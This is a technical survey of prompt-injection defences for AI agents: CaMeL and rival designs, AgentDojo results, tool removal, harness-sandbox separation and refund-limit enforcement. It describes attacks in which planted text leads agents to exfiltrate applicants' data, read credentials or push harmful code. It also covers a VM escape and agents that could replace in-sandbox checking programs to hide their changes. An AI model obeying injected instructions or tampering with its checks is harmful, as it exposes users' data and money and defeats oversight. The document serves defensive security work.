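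Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that untrusted data cannot add a call to the program. This guarantee holds even without any policies, but untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program sends one message when the calendar is full and another when it is empty, a stranger who can add entries can influence which message is sent.

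*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a formally verified alternative to CaMeL, found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a trusted label on a value that depends on untrusted data. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an e-mail asks for a quick reply. If the e-mail doesn't ask for one, `urgent` stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the e-mail made no such request. CaMeL also lets the planning model rewrite a program that fails, and the error messages can carry information from the failed run. CaMeL censors these messages, which reduces the leak but doesn't formally rule it out.

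*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is text, such as a document that produces a misleading summary. CaMeL also trusts the user's initial prompt, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). In Anthropic's exercise, in which an employee ran a harmful prompt supplied by a colleague, CaMeL's planning model would therefore have treated the harmful instructions as the user's own.

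The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an orchestrating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and passed a summary to a notification agent. The orchestrator's interpreter treated the summary as untrusted data, but the notification agent received it as part of its user's request. Text planted in the database then added an e-mail step to the notification agent's program, which sent the applicants' data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that refuses any instruction text derived from a tool's output.

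### What the defence achieves, and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from simulated accounts in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each attacker goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, is planted as text in something the agent reads. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. This originally gave 629 pairs, including 240 from the workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals. The current version has more workspace goals and 949 pairs in total.

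After each run, ordinary code inspects the accounts to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. A language model would be a poor judge because the planted text could hijack it too. The main scores are the share of tasks the agent solves without an attack, the share it solves under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

In the largest recent comparison, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (*CapLite*, 2026) ran CaMeL and four other defences with 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough for modest hardware. In every defence, the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces or checks.

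| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Tasks solved, no attack | Attacks that succeed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on which calls are permitted | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
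| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A list of calls, which code checks against the user's request | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935 attempts. With it, the agents also failed at more than half of the tasks they could otherwise do. Many of the programs the models wrote did not run, even after up to ten rounds of repair. With one model, this happened in 68% of runs because the model returned no code.

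The other defences failed differently. When a model wrote a bad policy for Progent, the software enforced it and let attacks through. Within one model family, the share of attacks that succeeded under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. Bad programs in CaMeL mostly caused tasks to fail instead, which is better if an action could empty an account.

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' design, is narrower still. The model commits to every action that changes anything before it reads any results, and code then checks that every recipient, amount and destination appears in the user's request. If the user describes a recipient without naming them, the agent has to ask. No attack succeeded, though an attacker could still corrupt the text of a message, as with a fixed plan. CapLite solved about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. CaMeL did better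 with models that wrote reliable programs, because its programs can loop over records, which CapLite's lists can't do.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that CaMeL solved 29 of 97 tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 35.4% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, again with no successful attacks. Both sets of results come from researchers promoting a rival defence, as do most of the available re-runs, but they roughly agree. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's.

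The choice of model probably explains much of the difference. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested stronger models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents divide the work. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models write better programs, so the reduction should keep shrinking as models improve.

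A user who wants protection against a false recipient as well as added calls can expect to lose more than 13.4 points, because the runs behind that figure enforced no data policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the share of tasks solved, to 37.5%. There are only 16 such tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

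Strong models also make the benefit harder to measure. On an AgentDojo variant with several agents, CaMeL reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. For GPT-5.5, the rate was zero with or without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and attackers in the public competition described earlier succeeded against every model tested. CaMeL offers a developer using such a model a guarantee against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, but the agent completes fewer tasks, and that loss is easy to see.

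CaMeL also takes more time and computation, although estimates vary. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and its figures for 17 tasks come to 1.9 times as many tokens. Users may mind the delay more. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 without it on 200 AgentDojo cases.

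### Taking tools away

A cheaper way to narrow an agent is to remove the tools it doesn't need. AgentDojo's first version included such a defence, the tool filter. Before reading any untrusted data, the model picks the tools the task requires, and the software disables the rest. If the user wants a summary of her e-mails, the agent keeps `read_email` and loses the ability to send anything. In 2024, with GPT-4o, the filter reduced the share of successful attacks to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacker usually needed to change or send something. The filter can also save money. *DRIFT* found that it used fewer tokens than an undefended agent, because the context no longer held dozens of tool descriptions.

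Debenedetti and colleagues described three limits of the filter. In 17% of their test cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack. The filter also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance because the result of one step determines the next. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker could plant text instructing it to wait until a later task gives it the tool the attack needs.

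Some developers argue that leaving a tool out of the model's schema, the list of tools and inputs it receives, is safer than checking each use at run time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that hands planning to a helper agent whose schema contains only read-only tools. The helper can explore the code and propose changes but has no tool for making them. An earlier version instead switched the main agent into a restricted planning mode, where it sometimes got stuck until a person intervened. Bui's experience is a good argument for the simpler design, but it concerns reliability and doesn't show how either version would hold up against an attacker.

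*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that removing a tool eliminates the risk that a model will misuse it, whereas training and instructions only lower that risk, and an attacker can raise it again. The paper proposes recomputing the list of tools at every step, so that the agent never holds permissions for the whole task at once.

Narrowing an agent by removing a tool works only if the tool is absent from the software as well as from the text the model reads. The tool schema is part of that text, and a model can produce the name of a tool the schema doesn't list, perhaps because a web page mentioned it. If the harness runs any call whose name it recognises, hiding the tool's description only makes the call less likely. The harness must refuse calls to unlisted tools, and that refusal is itself a run-time check.

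Removing a tool also protects only if no remaining tool can do the same job, so the agent can't keep a shell. Even a short list of commands can allow more than it appears to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to two standard commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. They recommend replacing such commands with tools made for agents, such as a search function that can only search, because the standard `find` command can also run programs on the files it finds. OpenDev restricts its planning helper, but the main agent that carries out the plan has a shell and every other tool.

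Removing a tool is also too blunt when the agent needs it later in the same task. A customer-service agent may have to change an account, but only after verifying who the customer is. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a check inside the tool call that blocked any change the agent tried to make too early and asked for verification. None of the 467 changes went through before verification, compared with 4.3% for an agent without the check, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. When the agent was instead routed through fixed phases, it still made 4.4% of its changes too early, and its success rate fell from 46% to 20%.

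Hiding a tool makes sense when the agent never needs it. If the agent needs the tool only under certain conditions or with certain arguments, only a check can enforce those restrictions. For example, a support bot that never handles refunds should have no refund tool, while one that does needs a check that limits the amount.

### Where narrowing becomes expensive

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' last case study is a coding agent that reads online documentation, installs software packages and submits changes to a project. Any page or package it reads could contain instructions to write insecure code, install something malicious or send secrets out.

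Users could approve every sensitive action, but that removes much of the reason for having the agent, and an attack can be hard to spot. For instance, instead of installing a malicious package, the agent could add a reference to it in the code and leave the programmer to install it. Another option is to let the agent read only trusted documentation and code, but the researchers acknowledge that this significantly limits its use.

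The safest design they consider is a dual LLM. A quarantined model converts the outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters, and the coding model sees only this list. The conversion would probably remove malicious instructions, but it would also remove the explanations and worked examples that programmers read documentation for. Willison doubts that the format is strict enough, because a 30-character function name can still read like an order.

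A coding agent has to read more than documentation. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to run a project's tests and fix the ones that fail. The outline of the plan is obvious, but nobody can write the fix before seeing the error. A CaMeL-style program could pass the error log to a quarantined model and save whatever code came back. The sequence of calls would be safe, but an attacker who could write to the log might determine what went into the software. The paper concludes that general-purpose agents have to revise their plans, and sometimes their permissions, as they work, and that securing those revisions is a central challenge.

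AgentDojo hardly tests open-ended work. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. The paper also argues that defences can score well on existing benchmarks by ignoring every instruction in outside text, even though some of those instructions are useful. Both features favour defences that commit to a plan early, so CaMeL's losses may well be larger on open-ended work than on AgentDojo.

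The alternative to narrowing an agent is to leave it general and train its model to resist attacks. *SecPO* (2026) did this with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and reports that strong attacks not used in training succeeded much less often. The trained model solved 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, as many as the original. In one task, the user asked it to check the rating of the shoes she had bought that day and, if it was below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The model found a rating of 3.2, searched for a replacement and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49.

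A program written in advance could have handled the shoes task, because the request includes the condition. It would fail if the need for another tool only became clear halfway through. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of CaMeL's failures in their tests to committing to a program before seeing the data. Training avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee protection.

Neither approach solves the problem of what to do when untrusted text is supposed to cause an action. A user might tell an assistant to read an e-mail and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. A rule that a stranger's message may trigger nothing consequential would forbid this task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls this the deepest open problem for defences of this kind. The current answer is to ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker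 can then try to deceive the user, and after enough requests the user stops reading them.

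## What changes when the harness is separated from the tools?

Removing a tool or fixing a plan in advance limits which calls the model can make. A coding agent needs its shell, so its developer also has to consider what the shell's commands can reach. In many agents, those commands could reach almost everything, because the harness, the model's code and the credentials shared one environment.

### Everything in one container

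A container gives a program its own files and processes and partly isolates it from the rest of the machine. Anthropic originally put every part of Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents, into a single container. This was easy to build because the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design connections between services.

But this meant that code the model wrote ran in the same environment as the credentials. A program can normally read the settings of its own environment, so a prompt injection only had to persuade the model to look there for the credentials. With a stolen token, an attacker could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions. Anthropic could have issued tokens with narrower permissions, but was reluctant to rely on that alone because it would have had to guess what a model couldn't do with them, and such guesses go out of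 date as models improve.

If the container failed, Anthropic also lost the session. If it stopped responding, engineers had to recover it without knowing what was wrong, since a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a container that had gone offline all looked the same from outside. Debugging it meant opening a shell inside the container, which in practice they couldn't do because it often held customers' data.

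The harness was designed on the assumption that everything it worked on was in the same container, so customers with private networks had to either link their networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

### Managed Agents, call by call

In the version Anthropic described in April 2026, the harness, the sandbox and the session log are separate services connected by a few calls. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends her request to the model, which responds with a call to run the tests. No sandbox exists yet, so the system creates one from a standard recipe with `provision({resources})`. The harness then runs the tests with `execute(name, input)`, which returns their output as a string. It adds each step to the session log with `emitEvent(id, event)`.

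If the sandbox fails halfway through the tests, the harness receives an error and passes it to the model like any other failed call. The model can try again in a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, `wake(sessionId)` starts a new one, which fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and needs only that to continue from the last event.

The log can't restore everything. Files that existed only in the failed sandbox are lost unless the system saved a copy, so OpenAI's software kit stores the workspace contents separately from the state of the run. The log also contains only what the harness wrote to it. If a harness crashed after issuing a refund but before logging the result, its replacement might issue the refund again unless the refund tool rejected duplicates.

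### One Git push

Developers use Git to track versions of their code. A push sends new changes to a shared copy on a server such as GitHub. The server accepts a push only with a valid credential, so the agent needs a way to use one.

In Anthropic's April account, software that prepares the sandbox uses the repository's access token to download the code. It also wires the token into the local copy's "remote", the setting that tells Git where to send changes. When the model has finished its fix, it returns a call which, in simplified form, looks like this:

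```
execute("shell", "git push")
```

The harness logs the model's push request and passes it to the sandbox. Git looks up the remote, uses the token to authenticate to the server, and uploads the changes. It then prints a confirmation, which the harness adds to the log and the model's context. The token appears in neither the request nor the confirmation.

This doesn't by itself prove that code in the sandbox can't read the token. Git normally keeps the remote's address in a file alongside the code, and any command could read a token stored in that file. Anthropic says it wants tokens to be unreachable from the sandbox, but doesn't explain in its April account how configuring the remote with a token achieves this. It gave a clearer description in June, saying that GitHub tokens stay in a vault (a separate store for secrets) and a proxy fetches them when needed.

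Managed Agents already used a vault for custom tools in April. The harness sends the tool call to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks up the service's credentials and makes the call, so the harness never receives them. An attacker who took over the harness might still misuse the connected services during the session, but couldn't steal their credentials.

### What the latency figures measure

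Anthropic reports that the split also shortened the time to first token, the wait before the model's first output. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy the repository, even if the agent only needed to answer a question. Now the model can start work before a container exists, and some sessions never need one.

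These figures measure speed, not security. A company could get much of the same speedup by starting its containers later, while still leaving credentials inside them. The figures also cover only the wait for the first output, so a long coding task may not finish much sooner. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts compares successful attacks before and after the split, so the security case rests on the design, especially on whether the credentials are out of reach.

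### What belongs on each side

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (April 2026) recommends a similar separation for much the same reasons. Developers should assume that attackers will try prompt injection and data theft, so they should keep credentials out of places where the model's code runs. A run should also be able to continue if its sandbox is lost, and an agent should be able to use several sandboxes at once.

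The table shows the main parts that OpenAI assigns to the control plane (the harness) and to the execution plane (the sandbox), and the problem that would arise if each part were in the other plane.

| Part | Side | Problem on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Harness | Code in the sandbox might approve its own requests |
| Tool routing | Harness | Code might reach tools that the developer had withheld |
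| Tracing | Harness | Code might alter the record of its actions |
| Run state | Harness | A dead sandbox would end the run |
| Working files | Sandbox | File operations might reach the harness's own files |
| Commands and generated code | Sandbox | They would run next to the credentials |
| Installed packages | Sandbox | A malicious package could attack the harness |

*Avalon-M1* (2026) supports this division in a setting where the agents themselves are the expected source of trouble. It trains groups of agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, and assumes they will use any capability their environment offers. The agents share a shell with full administrator rights, so the designers trust nothing inside the sandbox and keep the reference answers, network rules and record of tool calls outside it.

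Checks that run inside such a sandbox are unreliable, because an agent could replace the checking programs with versions that hide its changes. Comparing the programs' digital fingerprints with known good ones doesn't help if software in the same sandbox computes the fingerprints.

But moving work out of the sandbox can create risks. *Avalon-M1* discusses building and grading the agents' submissions on the server that holds the reference answers. This would make tampering inside the sandbox irrelevant, but the agents' code would run next to the answers, with network access, in an environment that every session shares. Code the agent can influence should therefore stay in a sandbox, even when it is run to check the agent's work.

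OpenAI and Anthropic handle credentials differently. OpenAI's guide for developers who run their own harness allows the harness to keep authentication, while in Anthropic's Managed Agents the harness never receives the credentials for connected services. Anthropic's arrangement seems safer if an attacker takes over the harness, but it requires securing a proxy and a vault. OpenAI's hosted service also offers vaults, so the difference is partly between products rather than companies.

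#### Two halves, two owners

Once the harness and the tools communicate over a network, different companies can run them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) describes an option for customers to keep the sandbox on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the loop. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) describes a service in which OpenAI runs the harness and the customer chooses where the sandbox runs.

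A company that hosts its own sandbox keeps its files and code there, but the harness's operator can still access some of their contents. Tool calls return strings to the harness, so any passage the model reads leaves the sandbox. The company also takes on some of the security work. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, the company must harden the sandbox and restrict its network access, and Anthropic doesn't inspect the software the sandbox starts with.

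Even a separate sandbox may need a credential. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a program called the executor, which runs in the customer's sandbox and carries out the harness's commands. The executor needs a key to connect, and OpenAI warns that the model's code can read it. The key therefore permits only connecting environments, and the application's main key stays outside the sandbox. Anthropic was reluctant to rely on narrow tokens like this, but a token that permits only one action leaves less to guess about how the model could use it. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* also tells customers to keep their main key off the machine where the tools run.

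A narrow agent may not need a sandbox. In OpenAI's *Architecture*, a developer can set the environment to `none`, which removes the built-in shell and file-editing tools. The shop's support bot could run this way. The harness would send each refund request to the shop's own application, which could check the amount before running the refund function. The model could not run its own code unless the developer added a tool for that.

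### Should the loop run inside the sandbox?

Anthropic has put Cowork's agent loop in three different places.

| Version | Agent loop | Model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Inside a virtual machine on the user's computer | Same virtual machine |
| Later local sessions | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine |
| Cloud sessions, the default by October 2026 | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Same sandbox |

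Anthropic chose the first design because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands and might easily approve a dangerous exception if asked. With the whole agent inside the virtual machine, no component outside had the authority to grant an exception. A hijacked model could damage the folder the user had shared, but it had no way to request wider access.

In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. This makes the process a target, because an attacker who can influence its decision doesn't have to break the sandbox.

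Anthropic moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine for reliability. Before the move, if the virtual machine failed to start, the entire assistant stopped working and couldn't help the user find the problem. With the loop outside, the assistant can still respond. Anthropic judged that the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections are available to the code the agent runs.

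That argument is sound for code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, when the virtual machine is down, shell commands fail with the message "workspace unavailable" instead of running on the user's computer. A loop outside the sandbox therefore doesn't have to include an unsafe fallback.

The argument is weaker for other actions. The loop on the user's computer also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. Permission checks in the application now limit these actions, whereas the first version also ran them inside the virtual machine. In Anthropic's experience, widely tested components such as virtual machines have held up better than the software it wrote around them. The move therefore left part of the agent's work behind a weaker boundary, and the added risk depends on how well Anthropic wrote the permission checks.

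The virtual machine can fail too. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI escaped it in July 2026 and reached files elsewhere on a Mac. Anthropic had assumed that the virtual machine would contain code when it judged that moving the loop weakened security only slightly.

A harness outside the sandbox also has to handle untrusted text and files. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision" and lists five other untrusted inputs: tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts a turn when no user is present. A flaw in how the harness handles any of these inputs could give an attacker access to whatever the harness can reach, which on a personal computer may be everything its owner can open.

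Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three such flaws in Claude Code. In each, an attacker could exploit code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before processing the folder's settings. Running the harness inside a sandbox wouldn't have removed the flaws, but it could have limited what an attacker gained from them.

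Cowork's cloud sessions run the loop and the code together again, but they don't restore the original single-container design. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says authorization tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, which holds only session tokens that expire within hours. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't change or bypass. Each session gets its own sandbox, and the system saves the session and its files to the user's account.

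Where the loop runs therefore seems to matter less than what the model's code can reach. Running both in one sandbox is much less dangerous if credentials, network rules and the authority to grant exceptions are all kept outside it. The code could still tamper with the loop, so any approval that protects something outside the sandbox also needs a check outside it. For example, when a Cowork cloud session requests a file from the user's computer, the request goes through the desktop app, and the user's permissions are checked before each local tool call.

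### Where MCP servers should run

An MCP server can run on the user's machine, inside the agent's sandbox or on someone else's infrastructure. Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there and sometimes broke when the virtual machine was updated. Some also had to work with programs on the user's computer, such as a database, which they couldn't do from inside the virtual machine.

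A local server running outside the virtual machine is like any other program the user installs, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which servers to allow. But the virtual machine no longer limits what the server can do. An agent that can't open a folder from its sandbox might still get the contents by calling a server that can. Under Lampson's rule, the server must therefore be trusted or confined.

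OpenAI runs local MCP servers inside the customer's sandbox, which confines them but may give them access to the same files and credentials as the model's code. In its hosted sandboxes, OpenAI currently requires outbound network access for these servers, and the developer can't use them with a blocked network or a short list of approved sites. Adding one tool can therefore open a network route for all the code in the sandbox.

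A remote server avoids both problems, since it runs neither on the user's computer nor in the agent's sandbox. A proxy can also hold the credentials for it. However, the server's operator can change its behaviour after the customer approves it, while an administrator can inspect a local program and pin its version. Anthropic advises testing servers from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first.

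To connect agents to a company's own databases, Anthropic offers a tunnel to MCP servers inside the company's private network. A small gateway there makes an outgoing connection, so the company doesn't have to put the server on the public internet. The tunnel protects the connection but doesn't restrict which records the agent may read or delete, so the server still needs its own limits.

Where a tool server runs should depend on what it has to reach. A remote server suits a calendar or customer database that is already online. A server that needs only the agent's working files can share the sandbox, provided it has no valuable credentials. A server that must control programs on the user's computer has to run there, and should get the same scrutiny as other software with that access.

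### What the split cannot prevent

Separating the harness from the tools doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to call. In the Git example, even if the model can't reach the token, an injected instruction could still lead it to push harmful code. The proxy would supply the right credential, and the server would accept the push.

To stop such actions, a reference monitor must check the request itself. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes a design that does this for cloud and infrastructure systems, and reports that a prototype, OpenKedge, blocked unsafe requests in its benchmark before they ran. The test used the paper's own prototype, and the formal guarantee depends on the design's assumptions, so neither provides much evidence about dangerous requests that the policy doesn't cover.

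The split also makes it easier to connect an agent to more sandboxes and services. In Managed Agents, one harness can use many of them, and different harnesses can pass them to one another. Suppose an agent that reads private contracts passes its sandbox to another agent that browses the web. The second agent may now have private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out, even though neither agent had all three before. A developer therefore has to review permissions again whenever one agent passes a sandbox to another.

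## Which layer should enforce which limit?

A layer can enforce a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on and the model cannot change the layer's decision. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund at most $100, and only on orders that belong to the customer making the request. The layer enforcing this rule needs the refund amount, the order and the customer's identity, but most layers around an agent never receive all three.

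The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls, which always give the same answer to the same input, from probabilistic ones, which are only likely to be right. The brief counts the model and the harness among the parts that fail unpredictably, and considers the execution environment and tool access better suited to deterministic controls. This somewhat understates the harness's reliability, since it can compare two numbers as reliably as any other software.

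| Layer | Information it has | Can the model influence it? | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and instructions | Everything in the context | Yes, the model makes the decision | Attacks the model doesn't recognise; harmful requests from the user |
| Harness checks | Each call's name and arguments, and the conversation | Only through the arguments if the check is ordinary code; more if a model does the checking | What a program does once it is running |
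| Tool or server authorization | The arguments, the caller's login, the service's records | Only through the arguments | Harm within the rule, or through another tool |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes, network connections | Not unless it can get a command run outside | Misuse of the files and connections it permits |
| Network egress control | Destinations; contents too, if a proxy decrypts them | Not if the control lies outside the agent's reach | Misuse of a permitted service |
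| Virtual machine | The folders, devices and connections the host shares | Not without a flaw in the machine | Damage to whatever the host shares |

### One refund through six layers

The developer could write the refund rule into the agent's instructions. The model's context contains most of the facts needed to apply the rule, but the model also makes the decision, and a persuasive message may change that decision.

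A harness check is firmer because, when the model returns a call to `issue_refund`, the harness can compare the amount with 100 before it runs anything. Checking ownership takes more work, since the harness has to identify the logged-in user and look up the order.

The refund tool runs on the shop's server, next to the order records, so it is the easiest place to check both. In outline:

```
issue_refund(order_id, amount):
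    order = orders.find(order_id)
    refuse if order.customer != session.customer
    refuse if amount <= 0
    refuse if order.refunded + amount > min(100, order.paid)
    payments.refund(order.payment, amount)
```

`session.customer` comes from the customer's login. If the model supplied the customer number instead, anyone who could get the model to enter another person's number would pass the check. The tool also keeps a running total of refunds on each order, because two refunds of $90 on one order would otherwise get past the limit. The database has to process refunds on an order one at a time, or two simultaneous requests could both pass before either was recorded.

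This code enforces the rule exactly, whatever the customer wrote. It doesn't establish that the customer deserves the money, so someone who falsely reports a missing parcel can still get $80 back.

The bottom three layers can't enforce the rule. A file sandbox limits access to file paths and processes, but a refund doesn't have to involve a file. An egress control that checks addresses treats a $5 refund and a $900 refund the same, because both go to the payment company's address. A virtual machine separates the agent from the rest of the computer, but the refund goes out over a connection that the agent needs for its work.

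Now suppose the shop gives the job to a general agent with a shell and the key to its payments account. The agent can bypass the check in the refund tool by using a shell command to send a refund straight to the payment service. The harness receives only the command, perhaps just the name of a script, so it may be unable to detect the refund, which is the semantic gap described earlier. The rule must therefore be enforced where every refund has to pass, either at the payment service or in a gateway in front of it.

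The payment service could enforce the $100 limit if it lets the shop attach that limit to the key. But it has no record of who is logged in to the shop, so the ownership rule needs a gateway that the shop runs. The gateway must also hold the key, since an agent with its own copy could bypass the gateway. OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep third-party credentials outside the agent's environment, in a broker that adds them to approved requests. A broker that checks only the destination wouldn't enforce the refund limit, because it would add the key to a $900 refund too.

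A general agent also makes "the customer's own order" harder to define. If an employee tells it to process the day's refund requests, no customer is logged in. The gateway then needs a trusted record, such as a support ticket, that ties each refund to a customer's request, and the agent must not be able to create or edit that record.

### How far to rely on the model

According to the Anthropic figures given earlier, prompt injection succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. Repetition alone could therefore account for the 5–6% figure. This matters for a shop because anyone can keep trying through its chat window for free.

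The benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection, and its low rates don't apply to every harmful request. In the exercise described earlier, an employee unknowingly ran a harmful prompt, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. In its view, only the environment could have prevented the harm, by blocking the outgoing request and access to the credentials folder.

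Repeating one prompt 25 times doesn't give a general failure rate, and the result isn't comparable with the benchmark's. But the result matters to the shop, where the harmful request also comes from the user, the customer who wants a $900 refund.

Claude Code also has an automatic mode that reviews actions in place of some human approvals. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run, so it misses roughly one in six. Such a filter is useful for conduct that no fixed rule describes, such as deleting more than the user meant, but it would be a poor substitute for a direct check that a refund is within a limit of 100.

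### What a harness can enforce

A harness can check a tool call before it runs, but once a command starts another program, the harness can neither observe nor control that program, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. For example, an agent might have permission to run a project's tests, and those tests can contain any code the agent has written. NVIDIA's security team wants the operating system to enforce the main limits because its controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

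Harness checks can still be quite effective when the calls themselves show what the agent is doing. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that designs a separate safety harness for each model and type of work. Each harness has written policies that guide the agent's model and any models that judge its actions, and a program that determines when to run a check and whether to block a call.

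The design process is a loop. A component called the Designer proposes a harness, and another called the Criticizer, which has no access to the test tasks, looks for rules that fit only the test examples, such as a ban on one file name. Harnesses that pass go through increasingly large trials with attacks and harmless tasks, and an Analyzer turns the failures into notes for the next proposal. The harmless tasks prevent the system from scoring well by refusing everything.

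Li and colleagues tested five models on file management, finance and telecom customer service, using tasks the design process hadn't included. The tests covered direct attacks, in which the user asked for something harmful, and indirect attacks, in which the instruction came from material the agent read.

| Defence | Harmless tasks solved | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed |
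|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

The comparison gives EvoSafeHarness an advantage, because it got a new harness for each of the 15 combinations of model and work, while the researchers adapted the rival defences only once. CaMeL is also designed on the assumption that the user can be trusted, so it isn't meant to stop direct attacks. Even so, reducing both kinds of attack this far while lowering task completion by 3.3 points is a strong result for the harness layer.

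The results vary widely by type of work. With EvoSafeHarness, direct attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time in telecom and 24.6% in file management. Telecom agents use customer-service tools, and all five of their harnesses checked whether an action stayed within the caller's scope, much like the shop's ownership rule. File commands are harder to judge. The worst result was for DeepSeek V4-Flash managing files, where 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded. Each combination of model and type of work had only 35 direct attacks, so one attack changes the rate by almost three points.

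The harnesses mostly checked actions rather than searching text for malicious instructions. Only two of the 15 kept a text checker, and both protected Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted injection best. A text checker built on the same model as the agent tends to miss the same attacks. In one finance task, the user ordered the agent to buy 45 shares, but planted text made it try to sell instead. The harness didn't detect the planted text, but it blocked the sale because it contradicted the user's order.

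Without the Criticizer, the selected harnesses scored just as well during design but lost an average of 19.5 points on new tasks. An organization that writes its rules by studying past attacks runs the same risk. Li and colleagues also found that the process often replaced several blocks on particular routes with one broader rule, such as a ban on sending data from a sensitive file anywhere the task doesn't name.

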